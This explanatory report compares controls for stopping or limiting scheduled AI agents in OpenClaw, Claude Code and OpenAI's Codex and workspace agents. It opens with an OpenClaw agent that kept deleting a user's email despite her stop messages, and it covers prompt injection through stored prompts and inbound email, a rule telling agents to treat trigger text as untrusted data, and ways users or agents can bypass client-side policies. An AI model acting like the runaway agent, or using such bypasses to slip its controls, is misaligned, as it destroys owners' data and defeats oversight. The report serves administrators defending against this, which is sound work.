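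This explanation is good but unconfirmed. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises TechCrunch's report, is more cautious than Yue's own post, saying that she "believes" the volume of data triggered compaction. CoClaw, a community site about the product, notes that OpenClaw's documents do not independently confirm it. The summary the agent worked from would show whether the instruction was lost. Without that summary, it remains possible that the agent still had the instruction and failed to follow it. Headlines about an agent that ignored its orders assume this happened, whereas Yue described an agent that had lost the instruction.

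PC Gamer also said the whole story might be untrue, partly because Yue never tried the single word "stop". But OpenClaw's code would have treated all three of her stop messages as ordinary conversation, which is some reason to believe her.

### Stop requests the agent has to read

OpenClaw already had a stop command that did not depend on the model. If the owner sent stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt as a complete message, the software ended the run itself. This old list appears in OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*. The software ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces but otherwise required an exact match, so "STOP OPENCLAW" did not work, though "STOP" would have. Even "stop!" would apparently have failed, because the same change added support for punctuation at the end. An X user later told Yue that "stop" alone would have aborted the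 run, and the code supports this.

Her actual messages went into the conversation as text for the model, and a setting determines when the model receives such text. Under the current default, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the Gateway inserts a new message into the active run just before the next model call. Other settings hold messages until the run ends. If Yue's installation used one of those, the model did not receive her messages while it was deleting mail. Even when messages are inserted into the active run, a shell command partway through a loop keeps running until it finishes or something ends it, because the model isn't called in the meantime.

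A stop request of this kind works only if the message reaches the model in time and the model interprets it as an order to stop and acts on it. An enforced stop only has to reach the Gateway, after which ordinary code ends the run. Yue's confirmation rule had the same weakness as her stop messages, since it too was only text in the conversation. An approval prompt for deletions, applied by the software around the model, would have survived compaction because it does not depend on what remains in the model's context.

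The scheduler switch would not have helped her, because she had given the agent its task in conversation and nothing in her account suggests that a timer started it. She was watching from a distance, so the run was not strictly unattended. But she could not get to the machine, and an owner who discovers a runaway scheduled job from her phone would have the same problem.

### OpenClaw's later changes to stop commands

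OpenClaw widened the list of stop phrases within about two days. Version 2026.2.24, released at 02:59 UTC on 25 February, added phrases such as "stop openclaw" and "please stop", support for trailing punctuation, and stop words in nine other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). The initial code change added "stop don't do anything" but deliberately left out "do not do that", and one of its tests checked that this phrase would not end a run. OpenClaw reversed that decision before the release, and all three of Yue's messages now end a run. The release notes do not name her, but the match is too close to be an accident.

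The software still treats a message as a stop command only if the whole message matches a listed phrase. "Stop deleting my email" is not among the documented phrases, so it would go to the model. Matching whole messages prevents a request to stop a newsletter subscription from aborting the agent that is supposed to carry it out. But people in a hurry don't consult a list, and the list also changes. OpenClaw's current help page includes "halt", which the February code lacked, and no longer includes "wait".

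The command `/stop` is easier to rely on because its form is fixed. The Gateway handles such commands itself, according to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*. `/stop` ends the current run, clears follow-up messages waiting in that session, and stops any helper agents the run has started. The Stop button in OpenClaw's web interface also ends the run from outside the conversation. Neither control is a master switch, because each acts on one session and the next message or scheduled job can start the agent again.

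Background commands are another gap, because stopping one depends on the model. According to OpenClaw's help page, the user should ask the agent to run a kill action with the command's session number. If Yue's agent had started its deletion loop in the background, a correct stop word could have ended the agent's run but left the loop deleting mail. When the loop finished, it could then have triggered another agent turn, whether or not the scheduler was on.

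Time limits also end a run without relying on the model to stop itself, though OpenClaw's defaults are long. The scheduler ends an isolated agent job after 60 minutes unless the job has its own limit, but the general default for an agent turn is 48 hours. A run like Yue's, started from a chat message, could therefore continue for two days.

Stopping the Gateway is the most complete stop that OpenClaw itself provides. All Things How, a website of technical guides, warns readers not to confuse `openclaw gateway stop`, which ends the Gateway process, with the chat command `/stop`, which ends the agent's session. While the Gateway is stopped, no message, hook or stored job can start the agent, but jobs registered with the operating system still run. The owner also can't use the agent for supervised work. Somebody has to enter the command on the machine itself or through a remote connection, which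 Yue apparently did not have. She might still have been able to use her phone to revoke the agent's access to her mail account.

If an owner uses this stop in an emergency, the catch-up rule applies when she restarts the Gateway. By default, OpenClaw schedules the recurring jobs it missed while the Gateway was offline, including the one that caused the trouble if it is still enabled. She can avoid this by starting the Gateway with `OPENCLAW_SKIP_CRON=1` and inspecting the jobs before she lets the scheduler run.

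## Claude Code's organisation toggle for scheduled tasks

Whoever runs the machine controls OpenClaw's scheduler setting. In Claude Code, an owner of a company's account can turn off scheduled tasks for every member. This toggle covers only tasks that run in the cloud. A company that also wants to stop Claude Code from scheduling work on users' own computers needs a different setting.

### Cloud tasks and their three triggers

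A cloud scheduled task includes a stored prompt, connectors and one or more code repositories. Anthropic used to call these tasks routines, and the old name still appears in the web address and some menus. The feature is still a research preview, so its details may change. Each task belongs to one person's account and is not shared with colleagues, and its runs count against that person's allowance.

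A schedule trigger starts the task on a repeating schedule, at most once an hour, or once on a chosen date, after which the task turns off. An API trigger gives the task its own web address and a secret token. Any program that sends a request with the token starts a run, so a monitoring system can start the task when errors pass a threshold. The token works only for that task, and deleting it immediately stops programs from using it to start runs.

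A GitHub trigger starts a new session for every matching event in a repository, such as a new pull request (a proposed change to the code). Hourly caps apply to each task and each account, and Anthropic drops events above them. Outsiders who can open pull requests can also start runs. If the pull request is in the task's first repository, the run starts from the submitted version of the code. The run also loads any skills (instruction files for particular jobs) stored in the repository, so a pull request that edits a skill could presumably change what the agent does. Filters reduce this exposure. In one of Anthropic's examples, the task runs only after a maintainer adds a certain label to the pull request.

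### What the owner's toggle stops

Team and Enterprise plans have the toggle in the organisation's settings, under "Remote sessions". Turning it off stops existing tasks and prevents members from creating new ones. Anthropic counts a task that only responds to pull requests as a scheduled task, so the toggle should stop all three triggers.

It is unclear whether turning the toggle off also ends a run in progress. Anthropic writes that existing tasks "stop running", which could mean that no further runs start or that current runs end. The first reading better fits the rest of the guide, where a task is the stored configuration, each run is a separate session, and a paused task won't run until its user turns it back on. Anthropic is more explicit about Remote Control, which owners can also turn off for the whole organisation. It says that sessions already connected through Remote Control disconnect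 when they next refresh the organisation's policy, about once an hour, if they run a recent enough version. It makes no such statement about cloud tasks, so it is safer for an owner in an emergency to assume that current runs continue.

If the owner turns off the toggle while the sales manager's inbox task is writing bad records to the customer database, the run may continue. The task belongs to the manager's account, and Anthropic's guide doesn't mention a list where an owner can see every member's runs. The manager can open the run as a session and archive or delete it. Her history then shows an archived run as cancelled, unless it failed, but the guide doesn't say that archiving stops a run in progress. Revoking the agent's login to the database would stop the bad writes even if the run continues.

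Anthropic also doesn't say what happens when the owner turns the toggle back on. Tasks recover from other interruptions in different ways. After a subscription pause, users have to turn their tasks back on, whereas a task that lost its GitHub connection can resume by itself. An owner who turned the toggle off because of a suspicious task should have members check their stored tasks before turning it back on, since any of them might start at its next trigger.

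The toggle also has limits that are easy to overlook. The web form for Claude Code tasks can also create scheduled tasks for Claude's chat product, and Anthropic's guide doesn't say whether the toggle covers those. Personal Pro and Max accounts have cloud tasks too, so an employee could presumably create one in her own account and give it any repository her GitHub login can reach. A company can require Claude Code on its machines to sign in to the company's organisation, but that wouldn't stop her from creating a cloud task in a browser at home.

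### Role permissions and the policy on cloud sessions

Two other settings can block cloud tasks while the toggle is on. One is custom roles. If an Enterprise organisation manages access with them, a member needs a role that includes the scheduled tasks permission. A company can therefore let only its release engineers schedule agents, which the toggle cannot do. Anthropic says that members without the permission can't create tasks. It does not say whether their existing tasks stop when an owner removes the permission, so the toggle is the safer choice for stopping those tasks.

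The second setting is the organisation's policy on cloud sessions, which are Claude Code sessions that run on remote machines, whether a person or a trigger starts them. Every cloud task runs in one, so a company that disables cloud sessions also disables scheduled tasks. Its staff also lose the cloud sessions they start and watch themselves. A company that objects only to unattended work would use the narrower toggle for scheduled tasks.

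Members notice these gates mainly through `/schedule`, the command that creates a cloud task from the terminal. Before version 2.1.227, the command still appeared when an owner had turned tasks off. Claude would ask about the schedule, repositories and prompt, and Anthropic's server would reject the task when Claude tried to create or run it. Newer versions hide the command, and typing it returns an "unknown command" error. This spares users the setup questions, but the error can suggest that they mistyped the command. The same error appears when someone signs in through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. Since version 2.1.268, the error message includes the cause if it is the policy on cloud sessions.

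The restriction works mainly because Anthropic's servers reject the task. Neither a user nor an agent with access to her files can change that through the configuration on her computer. Hiding the command alone would be a weak barrier, since users can also create tasks on the web and in the desktop app.

### Tasks on the user's own computer

The toggle does not cover the separate schedulers in the desktop app and the `/loop` command. Anthropic warned in an older version of its guide to cloud tasks, then called routines, that a local task in the desktop app "is not a routine". The current app lists local and cloud tasks on the same page, so a member may see cloud tasks stop while local ones keep running.

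If the computer was asleep or the app was closed when a local desktop task was due, the app checks the past seven days and starts one catch-up run for the latest run it missed. The form for creating tasks does not accept intervals shorter than an hour, but a user can ask Claude to run something every 30 minutes. According to Anthropic, the task's prompt is stored in an ordinary file in the user's home folder, and any change to it takes effect at the next run. An agent with write access to that folder could therefore alter a future task. Editing the file would not turn a paused task back on, because the file does not contain the schedule or the pause setting.

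Anthropic's guide to desktop tasks describes how to pause individual tasks but doesn't describe a switch that pauses all of them. Closing the app stops new runs on that computer until someone reopens the app.

The scheduler behind `/loop` belongs to a Claude Code session. It checks for due tasks every second and submits the stored prompt after the agent finishes its current turn. A session can hold up to 50 tasks. Recurring tasks delete themselves after seven days, which Anthropic describes as a limit on how long a forgotten loop can run. A task that fires every minute could still run about 10,000 times in that time.

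This scheduler has a master switch, the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON`. According to Anthropic's official reference, *Environment variables*, setting it to 1 makes `/loop` and the scheduling tools unavailable and stops tasks already on the list from firing. This includes tasks "already running mid-session", which probably refers to recurring tasks in an open session. Once the scheduler has submitted a prompt, the agent is carrying out an ordinary turn, and the entry contains nothing about the variable interrupting it.

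The variable does not cover everything that can keep running without the user. Background shell commands and background agents have separate variables. The variable's reference entry doesn't mention desktop tasks, which the desktop app starts from outside any session.

| Unattended work | Where it runs | How to turn off the whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud scheduled tasks | Anthropic's cloud or the company's own hosted environment | The owner's toggle, or the broader policy on cloud sessions |
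| Local desktop tasks | The user's computer, while the app is open | The guide gives only a pause for each task |
| `/loop` and other tasks in a session | The user's computer | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON` |
| Background agents | The user's computer | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_AGENT_VIEW` |
| Background commands and helper agents | The user's computer | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BACKGROUND_TASKS` |

Even with every variable in the table set, a developer could still schedule Claude Code outside its own schedulers by adding its non-interactive command, `claude -p`, to the machine's cron table. Anthropic also recommends GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs, as a way to schedule Claude Code. Companies have to control those jobs in GitHub.

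### Enforcing the local switch

Developers can each set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON` in their own terminals, but an administrator can enforce it through managed settings, which take precedence over user settings, project settings and command-line options. Anthropic states that a managed environment variable overrides the same variable in user or project settings. A value in a settings file also replaces one set in the terminal, so a developer who sets the variable to 0 there cannot undo a managed value of 1.

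Anthropic does not specifically describe this variable as an administrator setting, but its general rules let administrators set it. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a security vendor's tool for writing managed settings, includes it as an option. This shows that the variable is in practical use as a company policy, but the tool's description nearly repeats Anthropic's, so it does not confirm that the variable works as described.

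An owner can enter managed settings in Anthropic's web console, and Claude Code then downloads them. A company can also install them on each machine, either through device management software or as a file in a system folder. On Windows, they can also be stored in a part of the registry that the user can edit. By default, Claude Code checks the console settings first and the user-editable registry location last. It uses the first source that contains a policy and ignores most of what the others contain.

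Environment variables are an exception. Since version 2.1.223, Claude Code has combined them individually across the sources that administrators control. If the console's policy doesn't set the scheduler variable, a 1 in the file on the machine still applies. If the console sets the variable to 0, the 0 applies, because Claude Code uses the value from the highest-priority source rather than the strictest value. A console setting could therefore reverse the policy of a security team that distributes a 1 through device management. Versions before 2.1.223 ignored the file's variables whenever the console supplied a policy.

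A change made in the console can take about an hour to reach a running session, because Claude Code downloads managed settings at startup and then checks for updates every hour. A loop that runs every minute could fire about 60 more times in that period. Once the update arrives, the session applies a new or changed variable without a restart, but a variable deleted from the policy stays in effect until the next launch. An administrator can therefore restore scheduling sooner by changing the value to 0, which Anthropic defines as off for variables of this kind, than by deleting the variable.

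Managed settings on a device can't replace the owner's toggle because sessions on Anthropic's cloud machines don't read the policy installed on the user's laptop. Anthropic states that cloud sessions have no managed setting for individual devices. A company that wants to stop both cloud tasks and loops has to turn off the toggle and set the variable, but local desktop tasks can still run.

### When the settings cannot be fetched

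By default, Claude Code still starts if it can't download the managed settings. It uses the last copy it downloaded, which may predate the administrator's change. On a computer that has never downloaded them, it starts without them but still applies any policy installed on the device. During a normal first start, the session can also be open for a short time before the settings arrive.

If an administrator sets `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to true, Claude Code waits at startup for a fresh copy of the organisation's policy and exits if it can't get one. The setting is part of the downloaded policy, and Claude Code saves it, so later startups enforce it before they reach the server. To enforce it on a computer's first launch, before anything has been downloaded, the company has to install the setting on the machine. Anthropic can also require an organisation's settings before a session starts,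 even if the administrator hasn't chosen this.

A considerable drawback of failing closed is that a developer whose computer can't reach Anthropic's settings server can't start Claude Code at all, even for work she intends to watch. A company mainly worried about forgotten loops might reasonably accept a day-old policy instead. The case for failing closed is stronger where the managed settings also contain security rules that the company can't do without.

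The protection also applies only at startup. If the hourly check fails during a session, Claude Code keeps using the policy it already has. A loop that began before a network problem can keep firing after the administrator disables the scheduler, until the connection returns, the loop expires or someone ends the session.

Claude Code also skips the settings download if a developer's terminal directs it to a model provider such as Amazon Bedrock or to a different server address. Anthropic states that such a session starts without waiting for the settings, even with `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` on. An automated job that uses an API key from Anthropic's developer console receives a different organisation's settings, because the key belongs to that organisation. A policy installed on the machine applies in both cases.

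Anthropic describes the downloaded settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and says that on an unmanaged computer a user can bypass them without administrator rights. An agent running as that user may be able to do the same. Edits to the saved copy of the policy last only until the next successful download. A policy in a protected system folder is harder for the user or agent to change. A developer with administrator rights can still edit it, but device management software can restore the original on a schedule. The toggle for cloud tasks avoids most of these problems because Anthropic's servers enforce it, without having to download a policy to the user's computer.

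### Permissions during a cloud run

An organisation that leaves the toggle on depends on controls inside each run. By default, these give a new task all of its user's connectors. A repository can also declare additional tools in a configuration file, so the list of connectors may not show every tool.

By default, the agent pushes its code to a separate branch, but the stored prompt can specify another. GitHub then applies its protected-branch rules to the access the user connected. The agent acts under the user's name, so according to Anthropic, a rule the user is allowed to bypass won't stop the task either.

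Cloud runs normally start in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presents this mode as a compromise between approving every file change or command and skipping the checks. The classifier is supposed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. It would probably stop an agent from deleting all customer records, but it might well let the agent replace a correct address with a wrong one, because that looks like the job the sales manager asked for.

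Fixed rules take priority over the classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first checks rules that deny an action or explicitly require a person's approval. If a rule allows a command, such as one that runs the project's tests, Claude Code normally runs it without sending it to the classifier. Anthropic describes a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier instead.

A run continues after a single block. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude usually responds by finding a safer way or asking, though asking is of little use overnight, when the user is probably asleep. After repeated blocks, Claude Code shows a permission prompt in the run's session and waits for an answer. It also waits when an action matches a rule that requires approval. The user has to open the run from the task's page to respond. An older comparison table from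 Anthropic listed cloud tasks as having no permission prompts, so people who set up tasks at that time may not think to look for one.

### Turning off auto mode

An administrator cannot stop scheduled tasks by disabling auto mode. The setting `disableAutoMode` makes sessions that would have started in auto mode start in the default mode, in which Claude Code asks a person before most edits, commands and network requests. Anthropic says that a cloud task's run keeps the permission mode it launched in when auto mode is unavailable. The trigger still fires, and the run still copies the repository and uses the account's allowance.

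In default mode, the agent may read files for a few minutes and then wait at the first command that needs approval. In "Accept edits" mode, it changes files without asking and stops only for other actions. Disabling auto mode means a person, rather than the classifier, must make these decisions, and nobody is there to make them during an unattended run. A company would find stalled runs, partly finished work and a list of approval prompts in the morning.

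Local desktop tasks have the same problem with prompts. Anthropic advises users to run a new task once while watching and choose "always allow" at each prompt. Future runs then skip most of those prompts, but the drawback is that an approval given during a test also applies to later overnight runs. Users can review and revoke these approvals on the task's page. Administrators can prevent them with a managed setting that accepts permission rules only from the company and hides the "always allow" choice.

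Since version 2.1.319, users and administrators can also use the `denyInsteadOfPrompting` setting, which turns every unanswered prompt into a denial instead of leaving Claude Code waiting. The agent then continues with whatever it is still allowed to do. In auto mode, the turn ends after 20 refusals in a row. Anthropic's list of sessions the setting covers includes local desktop sessions but not cloud sessions. For the sales manager's task, a refusal is better than waiting if the remaining records are independent of each other, but worse if the agent has already made half of a change and needs approval for the rest.

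### Why a stored prompt does not count as consent

The agent has to give its stored prompt more weight than text on a web page, or it would treat its own task as a possible injection and refuse it. But Anthropic says the trigger establishes only that an authorised session on the user's account stored the prompt earlier, not that the user is present or agrees to what the agent now proposes.

One reason to keep the two apart is timing. The sales manager might have written "merge duplicate customers" when the database had three duplicates. If a faulty import creates 4,000 more, her instruction still describes the task, but she has not considered a merge of that size. Another reason is that the user may not have written the prompt, since users can describe a task in conversation and Claude then writes what the product stores. In the OpenClaw trials by Maloyan and Namiot, this way of creating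 tasks let an attacker's address into a job that the owner had requested. If a stored prompt could approve actions, an attacker who got text into it could approve them too.

This rule matters only when Claude Code requires a person's approval, which the prompt can't provide. In auto mode the classifier can allow most actions without approval, so Claude Code may still carry out a harmful instruction in a stored prompt if the classifier doesn't flag it as harmful.

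A program that starts a task through the API trigger can send extra text with the request, such as the contents of an error alert. Claude Code puts this text in a block labelled as untrusted data and tells the agent not to follow instructions inside it unless the stored prompt says to. It does this because anyone who obtains the trigger's token can start the task and send any text, so a valid token doesn't show that the user wrote the text. Claude Code applies the same label to text the user adds when starting a run by hand.

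The task's author therefore has to refer to the incoming text in the stored prompt, or the agent treats it as background. If she tells the agent to investigate the alert, it can use the text as information, but if she tells it to do whatever the message says, anyone with a stolen token gets much of the power the label was meant to withhold. The label is also an instruction to a model, like the warnings that failed in the OpenClaw trials.

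In "Accept edits" mode, a Claude Code run that starts on schedule or when the user clicks "Run now" can publish a new private web page without the user's approval. If an API call or a GitHub event starts the run, the software blocks publication until the user approves it.

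## OpenAI's role and approval controls for Codex automations and workspace agents

OpenAI gives administrators more control over what unattended runs can do than over whether they start. Codex automations are recurring jobs that the Codex app runs on a user's computer. OpenAI's documentation describes no toggle for them like the one in Claude Code, but administrators can limit the files, network connections and tools the jobs use. Administrators can also decide who may run, build and publish workspace agents, which teams share and OpenAI runs in its cloud.

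### What "never" means in a Codex automation

An automation attached to a project runs only while the Codex app is open and the project folder is on the computer. If the project uses Git, the automation can work in the developer's own copy of the code or in a worktree, a second copy that keeps the automation's changes separate from the developer's unfinished work and makes a bad run easier to discard.

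OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings that limit each step of a run. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask a person. If the organisation allows it, automations use the approval policy `never`, so Codex runs without asking, but the sandbox still applies. If the sandbox blocks an action, that action fails and the agent does what it can without it.

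One of OpenAI's examples is an automation that checks a developer's commits from the past 24 hours and fixes a bug she introduced. In read-only mode, the agent could find the bug but not fix it. It also couldn't use the network or other apps on the computer.

In workspace-write mode, the agent can edit the project folder and temporary folders, so it could fix the bug and run tests. Calls still fail if they need to change files elsewhere, use the network or work with other apps. A daily briefing, another of OpenAI's examples, needs the latest code and pull request titles from GitHub, so under the default settings it would presumably run without either. The mode also keeps Git's internal records and the project's Codex settings read-only, so the agent may be unable to commit its fix and can't loosen those settings.

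Full access removes these limits. OpenAI warns that full access is riskier for background automations and suggests workspace-write mode instead, with rules that let chosen commands run outside the sandbox. Users can also turn on network access in workspace-write mode, so the mode's name doesn't fully describe what an automation can reach.

Blocking the network doesn't cut off every outside service either. By default, Codex's web search uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, and it works even when the agent's commands have no network access. OpenAI also describes automations that check Slack and GitHub through plugins. Codex's network rules cover programs that the agent's commands start, so plugins presumably keep working, as connectors do in Anthropic's cloud tasks.

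### The fallback when an administrator forbids "never"

If an administrator forbids `never`, automations still run, but they use the approval behaviour of the mode the user selected. By default that is `on-request`, in which the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. The bug-fixing automation could still edit and test code at 3 a.m. If it needed to download a missing package, it would ask for approval, and the run would presumably wait until the developer answered. Under `never`, the download would have failed and the agent would have continued without the package.

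The fallback can also let an unattended run do more. Codex has an automatic reviewer, a second agent that can decide on approval requests in place of a person. It does nothing under `never`, because that policy doesn't allow such requests. If the developer has turned the reviewer on, forbidding `never` could let it approve the 3 a.m. download.

The reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions and must deny critical-risk ones. It can approve a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it. It is unclear how much authorisation a prompt written weeks earlier provides. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

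Administrators can require a person to review every request. For overnight work, though, allowing the `never` approval setting in a narrow sandbox is arguably stricter, because nobody can then approve actions outside the sandbox. For this to hold, administrators also need to forbid full access and check which commands the user's own rules allow outside the sandbox.

### Limits in requirements.toml

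Administrators use the file `requirements.toml` to set limits that users can't override. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, the file can restrict approval policies, sandbox modes and network destinations, stop Codex from reading certain files, and forbid particular commands. It can also list the approved MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. An empty list disables all MCP servers. If a user's setting conflicts with the file, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. An automation set up with full access would therefore continue in a more restricted sandbox if the file forbids full access.

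The file has no documented setting for turning off automations. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists the file's keys, and none is for automations or schedules. An administrator can lock individual features on or off, such as the built-in browser, but the documented feature names don't include a scheduler.

A later guide for school districts, OpenAI's *K-12 Workspace Settings* (2026, updated in October), supports this. It lists separate workspace permissions for using Codex on the desktop and in the cloud, but none for automations. Turning off desktop use would presumably stop automations along with everything else staff do in the Codex app. Available settings vary by plan, so some customers may have a separate switch for automations.

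An organisation can distribute the limits from OpenAI's servers, through Apple's device management system, or in a system file on each computer. Codex combines these sources setting by setting, and settings from the servers take priority. The server policy can differ between groups of users, but Codex applies only the first group policy that matches a person. If the first policy that matches a developer restricts only the sandbox, a ban on `never` in her second group's policy doesn't affect her.

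The cloud policy fails open. Codex first looks for an unexpired copy on the computer. If it has no valid copy and can't download one, it runs without the cloud policy, though limits installed on the computer still apply. A limit that must always hold therefore belongs in the system file. OpenAI says changes to the cloud policy apply immediately, but a computer with an unexpired copy may still run that night's automations under the old limits.

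Codex is stricter about enforcing the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide to the command-line version, reports that since version 0.150.0, Codex has blocked access when it can't resolve the sandbox policy. The guide also reports that version 0.149.0 removed the `untrusted` approval policy. One of OpenAI's sample requirements files still lists that policy, so administrators should check older files before upgrading.

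OpenAI (2026) has published parts of the Codex configuration it uses for its own staff. The configuration forbids full access, sends approval requests to the automatic reviewer, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires staff to sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace. Other companies also have a reason to require this sign-in, because the cloud policy applies only when a user signs in with a Business or Enterprise account. The published settings don't restrict when Codex runs.

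### Permissions for workspace agents

OpenAI launched workspace agents in April 2026 for work that a team shares, such as a metrics report every Friday. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, they were off by default at launch for Enterprise customers. An administrator can turn them on through roles with separate permissions for running agents, building them, publishing them to the company's directory, and publishing agents that have their own connections to apps.

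If the sales manager rebuilt her nightly inbox task as a workspace agent, she would need permission to build it, while her colleagues would need only permission to run it. Scheduling has no separate permission, so once she has built the agent, she can schedule it by choosing how often it runs.

The agent can also start from Slack, either on every message in a channel or only when someone mentions it. Another program can start it through the API with an access token. If she lets a colleague edit the agent, the colleague can publish new instructions, which the next nightly run would presumably follow.

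Roles are a clumsy way to stop agents quickly. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that turning a permission off in one role doesn't remove it from a user who has another role that grants it. For example, a sales manager with both the "Sales" and "AI pilot" roles can still use agents after they are turned off for Sales if AI pilot allows them. Changes can also take five minutes to apply. OpenAI doesn't say whether an existing schedule stops when its owner loses permission to run or build agents.

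### Suspending an agent

OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) states that administrators can suspend agents. The company's security overview describes unpublishing and deleting them through the admin console or an API. Deletion is permanent, so suspension is the better first response if someone may need to examine the agent later.

Suspension applies to an agent, so it presumably stops people from using the agent as well as stopping its scheduled runs. OpenAI doesn't describe what happens to a run in progress. An administrator could write a program to suspend every agent on a list, but this would not cover agents created afterwards, just as pausing tasks one by one would not cover new tasks.

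Finding the right agent may also take time. The compliance logs help an administrator identify scheduled agents by recording when users create, change or delete triggers. However, the logs are better for investigating a run afterwards than for catching it early, because events can take time to appear. OpenAI says 99% appear within 30 minutes. In that time, a nightly agent that writes a wrong address every ten seconds could damage 180 records.

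### Write approvals and agent-owned accounts

By default, a workspace agent asks for approval before it writes to an app, such as when it sends an email or edits a spreadsheet. This protects the sales team's database when someone is there to answer, but on a nightly schedule each correction would presumably have to wait for approval. The builder can choose "Never ask" or set different rules for particular actions, and has a reason to do so if the task needs to be finished by morning.

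Administrators can decide which app actions are available across the workspace, including whether agents can take write actions at all, and can limit the values an action accepts. A builder can add narrower constraints to one agent, such as allowing email only to addresses at the company's domain. That constraint would block some attempts to email customer data outside the company, even if nobody was monitoring the agent.

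The constraints don't filter what an app returns. In OpenAI's example, a rule against searching email for the word "confidential" doesn't stop another permitted search from returning a message that contains it. Limiting recipients is therefore more useful against leaks than forbidding search terms.

An agent also needs an account for each app. With end-user accounts, each person who runs the agent signs in with their own login. With an agent-owned account, everyone uses one shared connection. All of an agent's connections must be shared before it can run in Slack. If the sales manager supplies her own login for a shared connection, colleagues who use the agent may be able to read her mail or change records in her name.

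OpenAI recommends giving the agent a service account, an account created for software instead of a person, with only the access the agent needs. This also gives the company a better way to stop the agent in an emergency. If the database administrator disables the account, every run loses access to the database, whether a schedule, a Slack message or the API started it. The sales manager keeps her own access, which she would lose if the agent used her login.

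### ChatGPT tasks and switches for schedules alone

ChatGPT also has personal scheduled tasks, separate from Codex automations and workspace agents. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task can run once, repeat, watch for a change, or respond to an event in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. Paid accounts can repeat a task up to once an hour. Enterprise users can have up to 15 active tasks, and Plus users can have up to five. If a task needs approval to send a message or change outside data, it pauses until the user reviews the action.

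Event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day across all of a user's tasks. The daily limit is 24 times the hourly limit, so it adds no further restriction.

OpenAI lets administrators turn off event-triggered scheduled tasks while leaving interactive use on. *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a permission called "Allow event-triggered scheduled tasks", which is off by default in Enterprise workspaces. When an administrator turns it off, affected tasks can't process new events and may pause when they next run. OpenAI doesn't list an equivalent permission for timed tasks.

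A stranger's email can reach an event-triggered task, and it can also reach a timed task that reads the inbox when it next runs. One reason to treat the two differently is that the email can also start the event-triggered task, as in Zenity's demonstration, while the user chooses when a timed task runs.

Turning off the setting "Share chats and scheduled tasks in the workspace" stops members from sharing tasks and from scheduling tasks that others have shared. It isn't a general switch, though it is easy to mistake for one, and it doesn't remove existing tasks. A recipient who schedules a shared task gets a separate copy, so deleting the original or its link leaves the copy running.

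Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may also create a weekly update that the user didn't ask for, much as OpenClaw's setup creates its "Proactive check". The user can pause or delete the update from the list of scheduled tasks.

| Unattended work | Broadest documented control | Effect on interactive use |
|---|---|---|
| Codex automations | Permission to use Codex on the desktop | Blocks it |
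| Workspace agents on a schedule | Permission to run agents, though the effect on existing schedules is unclear | Blocks it |
| Workspace agents in Slack | Role setting for the Slack app | Blocks requests in Slack but not in ChatGPT |
| Timed ChatGPT tasks | None listed for these tasks alone | None |
| Event-triggered ChatGPT tasks | Permission for event-triggered tasks | Leaves it on |

The school guide also lists a preview permission for creating and updating "team tasks". It doesn't say whether those tasks run on a timer or whether the permission affects personal ones.

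### Narrowing unattended runs or forbidding them

Limiting what a run can do has an advantage over switching off a scheduler, because it works even when the company doesn't know what started the run. The limits in `requirements.toml` apply to Codex's desktop app, command-line program and editor extension. If a developer schedules a Codex command with cron on her machine, the job gets the same sandbox limits. Claude Code's scheduler variable would not affect a comparable job.

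The limits also cover automations created outside the form. Users can ask Codex to create or change an automation in an ordinary conversation, and a skill can do so too. OpenAI's example is a skill that schedules regular checks of a pull request and fixes problems that reviewers raise. Another example is a daily automation that reads recent sessions and improves the user's skills. An attacker's instructions could move from an automation into a skill and then into a new automation, but the sandbox would still restrict each run.

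Narrowing an agent's permissions does less to prevent mistakes within its assigned work. A sandbox that lets an agent edit a project also lets it introduce a bug there every night. Preventing that requires control over when agents start.

Automations and interactive runs are also subject to the same limits. Automations use the developer's default sandbox settings, and `requirements.toml` has no separate section for them. An administrator therefore can't require read-only mode for overnight jobs while allowing developers to edit files in interactive runs. To avoid restricting interactive work, a company may leave its settings looser than it would like for unattended runs.

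OpenAI's approach suits a company that wants agents to work overnight and mainly worries about damage outside their assigned work. A company that wants no agent to act without someone present, or that is dealing with a suspected attack, needs a further control. OpenAI already separates unattended work from interactive use in one of its products, through a permission for event-triggered tasks. This makes the lack of a similar permission for scheduled tasks harder to justify.

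### An office-hours policy

None of the settings described here lets an Enterprise administrator restrict agents to a range of hours, such as 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, so the administrator has to deal with each product separately. An hourly ChatGPT task, for example, runs 168 times a week, and only about 40 of those runs fall within those hours.

An administrator can ask staff to schedule timed ChatGPT tasks during office hours and can review the tasks through OpenAI's compliance interface, but can't stop someone from scheduling a new one for 2 a.m. Event-triggered tasks are easier to block because the administrator can leave their permission off. Turning that permission on every morning and off every evening would be less reliable, since each change can take five minutes, other roles may still grant the permission, and users may have to resume tasks that paused overnight.

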